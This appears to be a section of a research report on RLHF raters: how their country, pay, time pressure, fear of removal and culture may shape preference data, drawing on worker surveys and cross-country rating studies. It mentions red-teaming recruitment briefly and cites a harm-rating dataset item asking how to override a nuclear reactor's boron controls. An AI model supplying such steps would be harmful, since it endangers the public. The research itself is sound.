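According to beSpacific, Surge's list of websites for raters working on Anthropic's AI allowed Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine but barred The New York Times and Reddit. All five are American. If the rest of the list was similar, raters in any country would have drawn largely on American sources. Anthropic says it had no part in writing the list, so a vendor's preferences may override a rater's even if the lab didn't choose them.

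### What the three roles imply for geography

In Coyne's scheme, raters may extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence or hold authority, and each role leads to a different view of control through instructions and screening. Evidence about facts calls for different raters and checks than evidence about a community's opinions. The last column of the table applies Coyne's scheme to where raters work.

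| Role of raters | Whom to hire | Suitable check | Why location matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to decide as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' own answers | Only as a possible source of error |
| Supply evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters | Some knowledge is local |
| Supply evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither kind of agreement, because disagreement is part of the evidence | Raters must belong to the community or know it |
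| Hold authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Neither kind of agreement | The sample must come from the public whose rules it decides |

Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the first row. He argues that if raters exist to extend the designers' judgment, they don't need to be representative, and a lab should expect to favor people who resemble its designers. A lab could then hire raters in a lower-wage country to save money and use tests and instructions to remove any difference the location made.

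Anthropic's 2022 work on preference data took another approach, which Coyne classes as evidence. The researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose data was very poor. OpenAI used many raters from Southeast Asia and tested their judgments against those of its researchers, while Anthropic gave more freedom to a mostly US-based group. Two projects are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that the number of raters in a country can be a poor guide to their influence.

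Neither project gave raters authority in Coyne's sense, which would also require the designers to agree to be bound by the raters' decisions. Raters chosen for their English, availability and price are not a representative sample of the public. Replacing American raters with Kenyan ones would not change that, though it might provide better evidence about what Kenyans find offensive.

Coyne recommends using different procedures for different questions instead of choosing one of the roles for all of them. Designers could decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. People with medical knowledge, wherever they live, could judge a dosage. Raters who represent a community could report what it finds offensive, and a representative public body could decide whether a chatbot should take sides on a political controversy. A lab would still have to combine the results, and Coyne leaves open how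 much weight each should get.

Screening raters for both cultural knowledge and agreement with researchers can be self-defeating. OpenAI asked candidates which cultural groups they understood, which suggests that it wanted knowledge its researchers lacked. But it also tested candidates for agreement with those researchers on sensitive speech, so someone who recognized an insult the researchers had missed would have lost points. Coyne also warns that a company could select raters who agree with it, present their decision as independent judgment, and so appear less responsible for any harm that followed.

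### What raters fall back on

Detailed instructions probably make raters' location almost irrelevant for much of the work. Only 1.1 percent of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were requests for a moral judgment, and 7.7 percent were requests for opinionated content. Raters in different countries have little reason to disagree about whether a summary contains an invented fact. But those prompts came mainly from early users of OpenAI's developer tools. Cox notes that many people now use ChatGPT as a therapist or friend. Advice about a marriage or a parent leaves more room for cultural differences than a summary does.

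Even detailed guidelines leave some decisions to raters. OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT gave many examples of good behavior, such as not assuming that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the US president. But in borderline cases, raters had to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant and use their "best judgment". People used to different kinds of service could follow that rule faithfully and choose different answers. The instructions also counted promoting illegal activity as harmful, but the published excerpt does not specify whose law applies. A rater in California, where adults may grow cannabis at home, could accept advice on growing it that a rater in Kenya, where growing it is a crime, might reject.

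General words in the instructions cause similar trouble. A rater told to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply company policy, her own standards or those of her community. Coyne calls the result fragmentation, because the reward model learns from a mixture of answers to different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater can apply her own meaning consistently, so asking her the same question twice would not reveal the misunderstanding.

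A rater may fill a gap in the rules with something other than her country's values. If her job depends on agreement, she may try to guess what the researchers would choose. Time pressure can also lead to snap judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions without having a settled opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. Some disagreement between raters in two countries could therefore come from guesswork.

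More precise instructions give a rater in Manila less room to apply her own standards, but they also bring in more of the designers' standards, which come from a particular place as well. OpenAI first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. It substituted narrower questions, including whether an answer denigrated a "protected class", a term from American discrimination law.

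### Who looks for harm

Recruitment has a different effect in red-teaming, because a lab can correct only the faults that someone finds. In both red-teaming studies described earlier, all the participants were in the United States. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the study of how social position affects what people know, to argue that often only people in the affected group can anticipate how a decision will harm them. By that argument, having participants only in the United States is a weakness. A red team needs a wide range of backgrounds more than it needs exact proportions. One Kenyan on a team of Americans might notice an ethnic insult the others missed, whereas the same person's vote could have little effect on a large set of rankings.

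The definition of harm then determines how much of that knowledge the lab can use. For the red-teaming part of its 2022 preference data, Anthropic largely let raters decide what was harmful. Google DeepMind gave raters for its chatbot Sparrow a list of rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice, and asked whether the chatbot had broken them. A list makes judgments easier to compare across countries, but a rater who recognizes an insult known only in Nairobi has no way to record it if it fits none of the rules.

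## Surveys and fieldwork on raters' pay and working conditions

Instructions and screening leave raters some discretion, and working conditions may affect how they use it. A rater who has been at her screen for 14 hours, or who fears losing her account, might choose differently than she would if rested and secure. Researchers have documented these conditions fairly well but know much less about their effect on raters' judgments.

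### Pay, hours and job security in Kenya

The most recent Kenyan figures come from a survey by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, and Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which had about 1,100 members at the time. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives preliminary results from 57 responses. Respondents were about 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. AFP reports that the sociologist Antonio Casilli similarly found that labelers are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education.

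In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 Kenyan shillings from their main platform or outsourcing firm, and men earned 26,107 (about $200). When earnings were adjusted for hours, 94 percent of women and 72 percent of men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, so men's higher monthly earnings probably came from longer hours rather than better rates. Only two in ten men, and no women, reached WageIndicator's "Living Tariff", an estimate of what self-employed people need to cover living costs and work expenses such as internet access.

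Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week. Women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. Unpaid tasks in the survey included training, administration and contacting possible clients. Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future.

The timing probably raised the last figure, because Meta's withdrawal was putting more than 1,000 Kenyans out of work. Voluntary participation could also distort the results. If only 30 percent of Kenyan data workers were exhausted, but they were three and a half times as likely as others to answer the survey, six in ten respondents would report exhaustion, the same share WageIndicator found. The survey could also understate exhaustion, since someone working 16 hours a day may have no time to answer it. The groups are small too. If half the respondents were men, "two in ten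 men" means five or six people.

Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford, examined a single employer, Sama. For its follow-up assessment, Fairwork (2025) interviewed 32 current and recent workers in Kenya and Uganda. Sama did not allow site visits or a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found the workers through unions, worker organizations, other contacts and a public call on social media. It did not aim for a representative sample. It also reviewed company documents and met with managers.

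Fairwork scored Sama 3 out of 10 in 2025, down from 5 in 2023, but this does not mean that conditions got worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave credit for promised changes, while in 2025 it counted only policies already in place and promises that had led to real improvements. It found that some conditions had improved, but it could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier commitments.

In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238), more than the average respondent to WageIndicator's survey earned from their main source of work. But Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to people with several years of service. It could "bench" workers between contracts, leaving them to wait without pay for a possible renewal. Workers told Fairwork that fear of being benched made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. These accounts don't cover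 how raters choose between chatbot answers.

### Latin America and the United States

Mushro's survey of 30 Latin American annotators focuses on women, who often combine this work with unpaid care for relatives. Half the respondents said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently, and 71.4 percent had two or more jobs. Women complained mainly of low pay, lack of benefits and irregular work. Mushro describes a mother of two in Caracas who logs on to Remotasks at 4 a.m. because the tasks may be gone 15 minutes later.

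Mushro reports that 68.8 percent of respondents were women. If 30 or fewer people answered, that percentage is only possible with 11 women out of 16, so many respondents apparently skipped the question. Almost everyone recruited through MTurk or the survey company Qualtrics was a man, so most of the women must have been recruited through informal groups on services such as WhatsApp.

For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), two researchers interviewed 33 workers on three platforms in Venezuela and ten at an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires. They found the Venezuelans through Facebook and Discord groups and then through referrals. The platform workers earned about $20 a week on average, when the national minimum wage was reportedly about $1 a month. Losing an account could therefore mean losing nearly all of a person's income. One woman with diabetes used her earnings to buy insulin.

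The largest of these surveys was run in the United States by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, combines 160 survey responses with 15 interviews. They tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and sent it through worker networks. The invitation to their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* said the findings would support organizations trying to "build worker power", which may have attracted people who already had complaints. Some of the report's percentages are also inconsistent. For example, it states that 86 percent worry about money, but its breakdown adds up to 89.

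| Study | Pay | Hours | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| WageIndicator, Kenya, 57 responses | Monthly average of 21,850 shillings for women and 26,107 for men | Up to 229 paid hours a month | Nine in ten worried about their future |
| Fairwork, Sama in Kenya and Uganda, 32 interviews | Kenyan minimum of 30,805 shillings a month | Reports of unpaid overtime | Fixed-term contracts, with unpaid gaps between some of them |
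| Mushro, Latin America, 30 respondents | Half received payment only sometimes or infrequently | 71.4 percent had two or more jobs | Irregular supply of tasks |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, United States, 160 responses | Median of $15 an hour | Median of 29 paid hours a week | 31 percent had been suspended at some point |

At the American medians, a month's work pays about $1,900 before tax, compared with about $200 for the Kenyan men. The two groups' complaints are more alike than their pay. Two-thirds of the American respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid when none were available. A quarter relied on public assistance.

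The American survey also has the clearest recent figures on disturbing material. Employers had asked 70 percent of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62 percent had no mental health support from their employer. Most could opt out, but 11 percent said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign. The best-known Kenyan evidence concerns content moderation and labeling toxic text, including work for OpenAI for which Sama's staff earned less than $2 an hour, so it doesn't show how often people who rank chatbot answers see similar material.

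### What raters value in the work

Many raters want better terms but also want to keep the job. The American respondents valued working from home and choosing their hours. About a third reported a disability, and several interviewees said the work suited people whose health or family duties ruled out an ordinary workplace. Some had made friends through it, and many took pride in improving AI answers.

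At the firm in Buenos Aires, which recruited young people from slums, workers were proud to have a desk job after years of informal work such as cleaning and construction. One, who had lost her previous job, said, "Now I have a desk, a future, and I feel appreciated". Venezuelans valued an income in dollars while inflation was destroying the bolívar's value. Several of Mushro's respondents gave financial independence as their main reason for doing the work.

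These benefits do not cancel out the complaints, and they can make raters more cautious. A rater who would struggle to find a comparable job has a strong reason to follow instructions even when she thinks they are wrong.

### Haste

Critics often argue that these conditions harm AI systems as well as workers. In a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, eight Democratic members of Congress warned AI companies that poor conditions could undermine accuracy and introduce bias. The letter did not measure this effect, which could arise in several ways.

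In the American survey, 69 percent of respondents had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those respondents said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A rater at the vendor Telus described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. More than 60 percent of respondents sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because of the time limits. Time limits may therefore affect which answers get judged, since raters have the most reason to skip long or difficult ones.

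Studies of other tasks support part of this concern. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made participants less accurate and more reliant on an AI's advice. But in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, and faster labels showed no more disagreement than slower ones. The students set their own pace, however, and speeding up through practice is different from rushing to meet a deadline. Neither study measured how a deadline changes people's choices between chatbot answers.

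### Fear of removal

A rater worried about losing pay may choose the answer she thinks the client expects. Some of the 210 instruction documents in *The Data-Production Dispositif* contained threats to ban workers for low-quality answers and withhold their pay. Platforms paid workers only once they had earned a minimum of between $5 and $12, and anyone banned before then lost the money. At the firm in Buenos Aires, managers told workers to think about "what the client might want".

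One Venezuelan worker, called Gonzalo in the study, labeled hateful posts. He said the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently, and would mark his work as wrong if he labeled it hateful. His account shows how fear of a penalty can keep a local judgment out of the data even when the rater is aware of it.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) describes the same behavior among people labeling misogynistic tweets. Some followed definitions that conflicted with their own values, and participants said they could lose their pay if they departed from the instructions. One said they would rely on their own idea of hate speech only if the task gave no definition. A lab that used such raters to learn what a community finds offensive would get labels that reflect the lab's own definition instead.

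Unclear rules make guessing more likely. Only 14 percent of the American respondents thought their employer clearly stated what they had to do to stay in good standing. If a lab or vendor also checks whether raters agree with an expected answer, it can't use that check to distinguish a successful guess from a sincere judgment.

Who evaluates the work can also affect how people do it. In an experiment on writing image captions, *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) found that people wrote an average of 251 characters in 85 seconds when ChatGPT would evaluate them, compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds when a person would. However, the experiment involved writing rather than labeling, and participants faced no threat of removal. The evidence on fear itself comes only from interviews, which show that some workers suppress their own views but not how many labels change as a result.

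### Using a chatbot to do the task

Raters can also use a chatbot to make their judgments. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked MTurk workers to summarize text, then checked their keystrokes and writing for signs of chatbot use. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used one. A chatbot can save much more effort on a summary than on a choice between two answers, so the rate may not apply to ranking. The estimate also dates from 2023, when chatbots were far less capable.

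A worker at GlobalLogic said managers told raters to ask Gemini about anything they didn't know instead of researching it themselves. OpenAI, by contrast, has cut off contractors for using AI.

Even a rater who only consults a chatbot may move toward its view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which some of the 410 annotators saw a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions did not save time, but they made annotators more confident and shifted the overall pattern of labels toward the model's. Researchers have measured both chatbot use and its influence on labels, but not in an AI lab's own preference data.

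Raters' use of the same chatbot would tend to make their countries look more alike. Suppose raters in one country choose an answer 70 percent of the time and raters in another choose it 40 percent of the time. If the chatbot supplies 40 percent of the judgments in both places, the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. A lab could then hire people in both countries and still lose much of the difference between their views.

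### Fatigue and distress

Abdulmumin and colleagues' tweet study is one of the few to track labeling over time. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, about two months later. The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they were paying less attention.

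Fatigue is not the only possible explanation. Agreement (kappa) was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. Longer runs of one label could also occur if more of the later tweets had the same sentiment. Lower agreement also doesn't show that the labels shifted toward one kind of answer. If tired raters make random errors, averaging many judgments removes much of the error.

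Raters can also be inconsistent without any sign of unusual strain. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In one of their two datasets, the typical rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral measures explained little of the inconsistency. Less consistent raters tended to judge content as less harmful, so if exhaustion makes people inconsistent, it might also make harm labels more lenient, though no one has tested this.

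Distress might also affect which answers raters prefer. The vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association told AFP that workers develop anxiety and depression as well as back and eyesight problems. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained strain leads raters to prefer answers that comfort the user at once and postpone advice. In the earlier example of a user panicking about a presentation, such a rater would be more likely to choose the warm answer over the brisk one.

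### The rater state model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk begin with the probability p₀ that an unstrained rater prefers one answer. Strain changes that probability by δ, and raters make a fraction f of the comparisons under strain. The average probability in the data is then

$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

When β is small, a small shift in the labels can become a large one in the chatbot. Suppose unstrained raters choose the warm answer half the time, and strain raises that rate by 15 percentage points in 20 percent of comparisons. The average becomes 53 percent, which gives the warm answer a reward advantage of 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the ideal trained chatbot gives the warm one 53 percent of the time when β is 1 and 77 percent when β is 0.1.

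Collecting more comparisons does not help if the strained share stays the same, because the average is still off by fδ. Raters who work for the same vendor may also make similar judgments because they share conditions, so each one adds less new information. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less certain but does not increase the shift. Checks on agreement between raters may also miss the shift, since people under the same strain can agree with each other.

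The paper proposes an audit of finished models with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. Auditors would collect at least five answers to each prompt and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and its ratio of validation to redirection. If strain had shaped the reward, unusually strong validation should appear mainly in answers to distressed users, whereas general training for warmth should raise validation across all prompts.

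The cause of that pattern would remain unclear, because a company could deliberately train its chatbot to comfort grieving people but answer factual questions plainly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that only records of individual raters or controlled experiments could link the pattern to strain. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to disturbing material, and only labs or vendors have the records to test it.

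The paper contains no data from raters and no audit results, and its values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative. Its planned pilot would compare three training stages of a small Tülu 3 model, mainly to check whether the measures are reliable. The pilot could not directly detect strain in human raters, because GPT-4o, not people, judged the new comparisons used to train that model. The supporting evidence on strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling. For now, rater state bias is a testable hypothesis, and the size and even the direction of δ are unknown.

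### Separating conditions from culture

If raters in Nairobi prefer the warm answer 10 percentage points more often than raters in Ohio, the preference data cannot show whether the cause is local ideas about kindness or longer shifts. The two could also work in opposite directions, for example if culture widened the gap by 20 points and working conditions narrowed it by 10.

The worker surveys cannot show how raters' country or working conditions affect their judgments, because they did not record those judgments. Even if they had, a Kenyan respondent and an American one differ in country, pay, employer and task all at once, so the surveys could not separate the effects of each. Self-selection also makes the difference in conditions uncertain. A union's survey in one country may reach mostly people with grievances, while a survey through a vendor may reach mostly those who are still getting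 work. A larger sample recruited the same way would have the same bias.

Poor working conditions occur across cultures. Filipino workers who labeled data for self-driving cars reported earning less than the legal minimum, according to SOMO. The Nation (2025) reports that subcontracted staff at GlobalLogic in the United States earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages. If haste or fear distorts raters' judgments, better pay and longer deadlines in Nairobi could reduce the distortion without changing the raters' culture. Moving the work to Ohio would not necessarily remove it.

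To measure the effect of working conditions, researchers would have to randomly assign raters in the same country to different deadlines, shift lengths or pay. They would have to give raters in several countries the same prompts, instructions and time limits, with pay of similar local value, to measure the effect of culture.

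## Experiments comparing raters from different countries

Several research teams have asked people in different countries to judge the same text or answer the same questions. Raters from different regions disagree noticeably about what is offensive but much less about everyday advice. The two studies best suited to comparing disagreement within and between countries found nearly as much within countries as between them, or more.

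### Three earlier datasets

The widest comparison covers social media comments, not chatbot answers. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale from not offensive to extremely offensive, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Raters in Brazil, China and Egypt gave significantly different labels from the rest. Ratings also varied with people's moral values, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire on subjects such as care, authority and purity.

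Davani and colleagues chose comments for D3CODE that were likely to divide people. Half came mostly from the middle of the toxicity range, where earlier raters had disagreed, and another 40 percent mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. D3CODE is therefore good evidence that a rater's region can affect judgments of contentious text, but it would exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary chatbot use.

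Two other datasets are closer to the work of an AI lab. DICES (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023) contains several people's safety ratings of each chatbot conversation. For PRISM (2024), Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people talk to 21 models, often about subjects involving values, and choose between the answers. PRISM contains 27,172 comparisons, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists only one rater per prompt. If British and American raters preferred different kinds of answers, it could be because they asked different questions.

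### Community Alignment and its five-country survey

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, removed that problem by surveying 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast, and picked the best of four short answers to each. They read the answers in their country's language, except in India, where half read them in Hindi and half in English.

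The researchers picked three of the four answers to differ in values. For 70 percent of the prompts, these three differed along one of two scales based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. Two of the three answers represented the ends of the scale and the other represented the middle. The fourth answer was the default from Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. Each person's score on a scale was the average of their choices, counting the three picked answers as 0, 0.5 and 1.

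Scores were distributed similarly in all five countries, clustering around the middle with many people well to either side. The two scales explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, but they did not here. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday matters, whereas the original survey asks about topics such as God, abortion and national pride.

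The spread within each country is probably smaller than it looks, because each score depends on very few choices. A participant saw about seven prompts for each scale, and the main analysis left out every prompt on which the participant chose the Llama answer. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time, which leaves about three choices per scale. With so few choices, about 30 percent of people would score below 0.2 or above 0.8 even if everyone picked at random among the other three answers. Random picking would also produce a cluster around the middle in every country.

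However, the choices were not all random. Participants would have chosen the Llama answer 25 percent of the time by chance, but they chose it 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. The 26-point gap between Americans and Indians is the clearest difference between countries in the survey.

A reward model trained on either country's data would push a chatbot toward the Llama answer, but because of this gap, the American data would push it harder. If the other three answers split the remaining choices equally, the Llama answer would beat any one of them 82 percent of the time in the United States and 62 percent of the time in India. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those rates correspond to reward leads of about 1.5 and 0.5.

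It is less clear that the gap reflects values. The Llama answer usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, which may have put some Indians off. But half of the Indian participants read it in Hindi translation, and its style may have differed from the other answers, which Llama wrote to represent particular perspectives. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If attentive Indians liked the Llama answer as much as Americans did, 72 percent of the Indian participants would have had to choose at random to bring the Indian rate down to 35 percent.

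Ordinary preference data might hide differences that this survey could detect, because a rater can't choose a religious answer if the model doesn't offer one. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from 21 models in the usual way. On average, 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that represented diverse values, those shares rose to 60 and 53 percent. Raters in Delhi and Ohio may produce similar data partly because they have similar answers to choose from.

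Zhang and colleagues used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 2,582 prompts have at least ten raters each. They told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, whereas OpenAI had tested InstructGPT's raters for agreement with its researchers. They tried to keep politics, health and human rights out of the fixed prompts, although raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts. They left a detailed analysis of differences between the countries to future work.

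### Values in four Asian countries

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied people's values directly instead of their choices between chatbot answers. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, including at least 150 in each country. Participants filled in two standard values questionnaires, then picked questions they considered culturally important, ranked the values at stake and wrote their own answers.

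On one of the questionnaires, the average distance between demographic groups within a country, defined by age, gender, region or ethnicity, was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between countries. Smaller groups vary more by chance, which could inflate the first figure, but the demographic groups also differed from their country's full sample more than random subsets of participants did. Replacing younger raters with older ones in the same country might therefore change a lab's data nearly as much as moving the work to a neighboring country.

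People's general values poorly predicted their judgments in particular situations. Yao and colleagues used people's questionnaire answers to predict which of two values they would rank higher on a specific question, and the predictions were right about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and justice, but less on personal life choices. A country's results in the World Values Survey may therefore be of little use in predicting how its raters would judge a chatbot's advice.

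People can also give the same answer for different reasons. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean emphasized accurate information, and the Chinese participant emphasized public safety and social order. Their choices would look identical in preference data.

Yao and colleagues also used an AI classifier to sort the reasons that PRISM's raters gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Of the explanations, 11.4 percent mentioned agreement with the answer's values, 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 percent mentioned accuracy. If values decided 11.4 percent of choices, and two countries differed by 30 percentage points on those choices alone, the overall gap would be about 3 points. The true share could be higher, because raters don't always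 state their reasons and their values can affect what they find helpful.

### Everyday dilemmas

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between raters of different nationalities. The 550 raters were mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom. Ten raters judged each of 2,262 dilemmas, choosing the better of two actions. The dilemmas tested empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotion regulation. In one, a manager who is afraid of layoffs must decide whether to admit it to a frightened team or stay composed.

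English raters, American raters, and all other raters as a group each chose the more empathetic action 42 percent of the time. The largest gap on any trait was 4 points, between English and American raters on emotion regulation.

This is weak evidence that people agree across countries. Raters who were neither English nor American supplied only about 7 percent of the ratings, and the study treats them as one group. Averages over many dilemmas can also hide disagreement. If English raters always chose the empathetic action in half of the dilemmas and never in the other half, and American raters did the reverse, both groups would score 50 percent while disagreeing about every dilemma.

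The questions probably also reduced disagreement. In many of the dilemmas, practical facts favor one side. For example, all ten raters advised a user to check their savings and work schedule before buying a trip to Iceland in a five-minute sale. A rater can give that advice without taking a position on God, a political party or the standing of an ethnic group. Whether a comment is offensive depends more on local history and on whom it insults, which may be the rater's own group. Advice about contradicting a parent or a boss might differ more between countries than advice about a holiday, particularly if the countries were less alike than England and the United States.

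| Study | Raters | Task | Difference between countries | Disagreement within countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues | 4,309 in 21 countries | Rate how offensive comments are | Significantly different labels in Brazil, China and Egypt | Ratings varied with individuals' moral values |
| Zhang and colleagues, survey | 15,000 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Choose the best of four answers | Similar value scores; 35 to 61 percent chose the Llama answer | Wide spread in every country |
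| Yao and colleagues | Over 700 in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore | Report and rank values | Average distance of 0.354 | Average distance of 0.306 between demographic groups |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 550, mostly in the US and UK | Choose the better of two actions | At most 4 points between nationality groups | From even splits to unanimity, depending on the dilemma |

### Unstable answers

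A gap between two countries' ratings is evidence of different values only if the ratings express views that people really hold. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by checking whether each person gave similar scores to similar material. They used PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of prompts that had nearly the same meaning and were rated by the same person, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

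Some PRISM raters scored the same exchange more than once, and the researchers examined 44 cases in which those scores conflicted. They attributed 57 percent of the cases to raters having no real preference, often because the exchange was a bare greeting, and 32 percent to preferences that raters formed on the spot. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Only one of the 44 cases looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These classifications depend on the researchers' reading of each case.

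PluriHarms compared the scores raters gave to two wordings of the same request. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Sensitivity to wording matters for comparisons between countries because translating a request, or reading it in English as a second language, can change which words stand out.

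The finding that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts uses another measure:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within one type of harm}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores for one type of harm, such as privacy violations, vary as much as scores drawn at random from everything that person rated. A lower ratio suggests that the person has a more settled view of that type of harm. But prompts about the same type of harm can differ in severity, so a careful rater who distinguishes mild cases from severe ones would also have a higher ratio.

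The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so removing them also removes many lenient raters, which could explain some of the changed verdicts. The number of raters also matters, because one different vote can reverse a close decision on a small panel. In a simulation with panels of five, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half.

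All of the *PluriHarms* raters were in the United States and worked in English, yet nearly one verdict in five changed. If a lab found that Kenyan and American raters reached different verdicts on a similar share of prompts, it would have to check how consistent each group was before concluding that their values differed.

Random answers can create a gap between countries that agree. Suppose 80 percent of people in each of two countries prefer answer A to answer B. If 10 percent of raters in the first country and 40 percent in the second choose at random, raters will choose A 77 percent of the time in the first and 68 percent in the second. Random answers can also hide real differences, as can raters' use of the same chatbot.

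Inconsistency can also push ratings in one direction. Suppose the 13-point difference in harm scores held everywhere, and the less consistent group made up 30 percent of raters in one country and 70 percent in another. Raters in the second country would then appear about 5 points more tolerant of harmful prompts, even if the consistent raters in both countries agreed.

Davani and colleagues found a possible sign of such a difference. Raters could mark a comment as one they did not understand, and those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that included China. Native English speakers are unlikely to understand English comments less well, so raters elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion and given a score anyway, although the data can't confirm this.

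Interviews can reveal that raters mean different things by a word such as "offensive", and so can statistical tests of whether an item works the same way in different groups, but consistency checks can't. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that raters repeat 5 to 8 percent of their items to measure how much each person's answers change between occasions. If researchers did this in every country, they could compare that change with the gap between countries.

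### How far raters represent their countries

Even if raters gave perfectly stable answers, the results would describe only those raters. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported strong English. They aimed for at least 15 percent of raters in each region to be 50 or older, but in Sub-Saharan Africa only 10 percent were, and 60 percent were 30 or younger.

The raters for Community Alignment were also unusual. In India, 74 percent were under 35, 69 percent were men and 82 percent had completed post-secondary education. Zhang and colleagues had tried to match each country's generative AI users rather than its whole population, but still missed their targets. The instructions were in English everywhere, which excluded people who did not know the language. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

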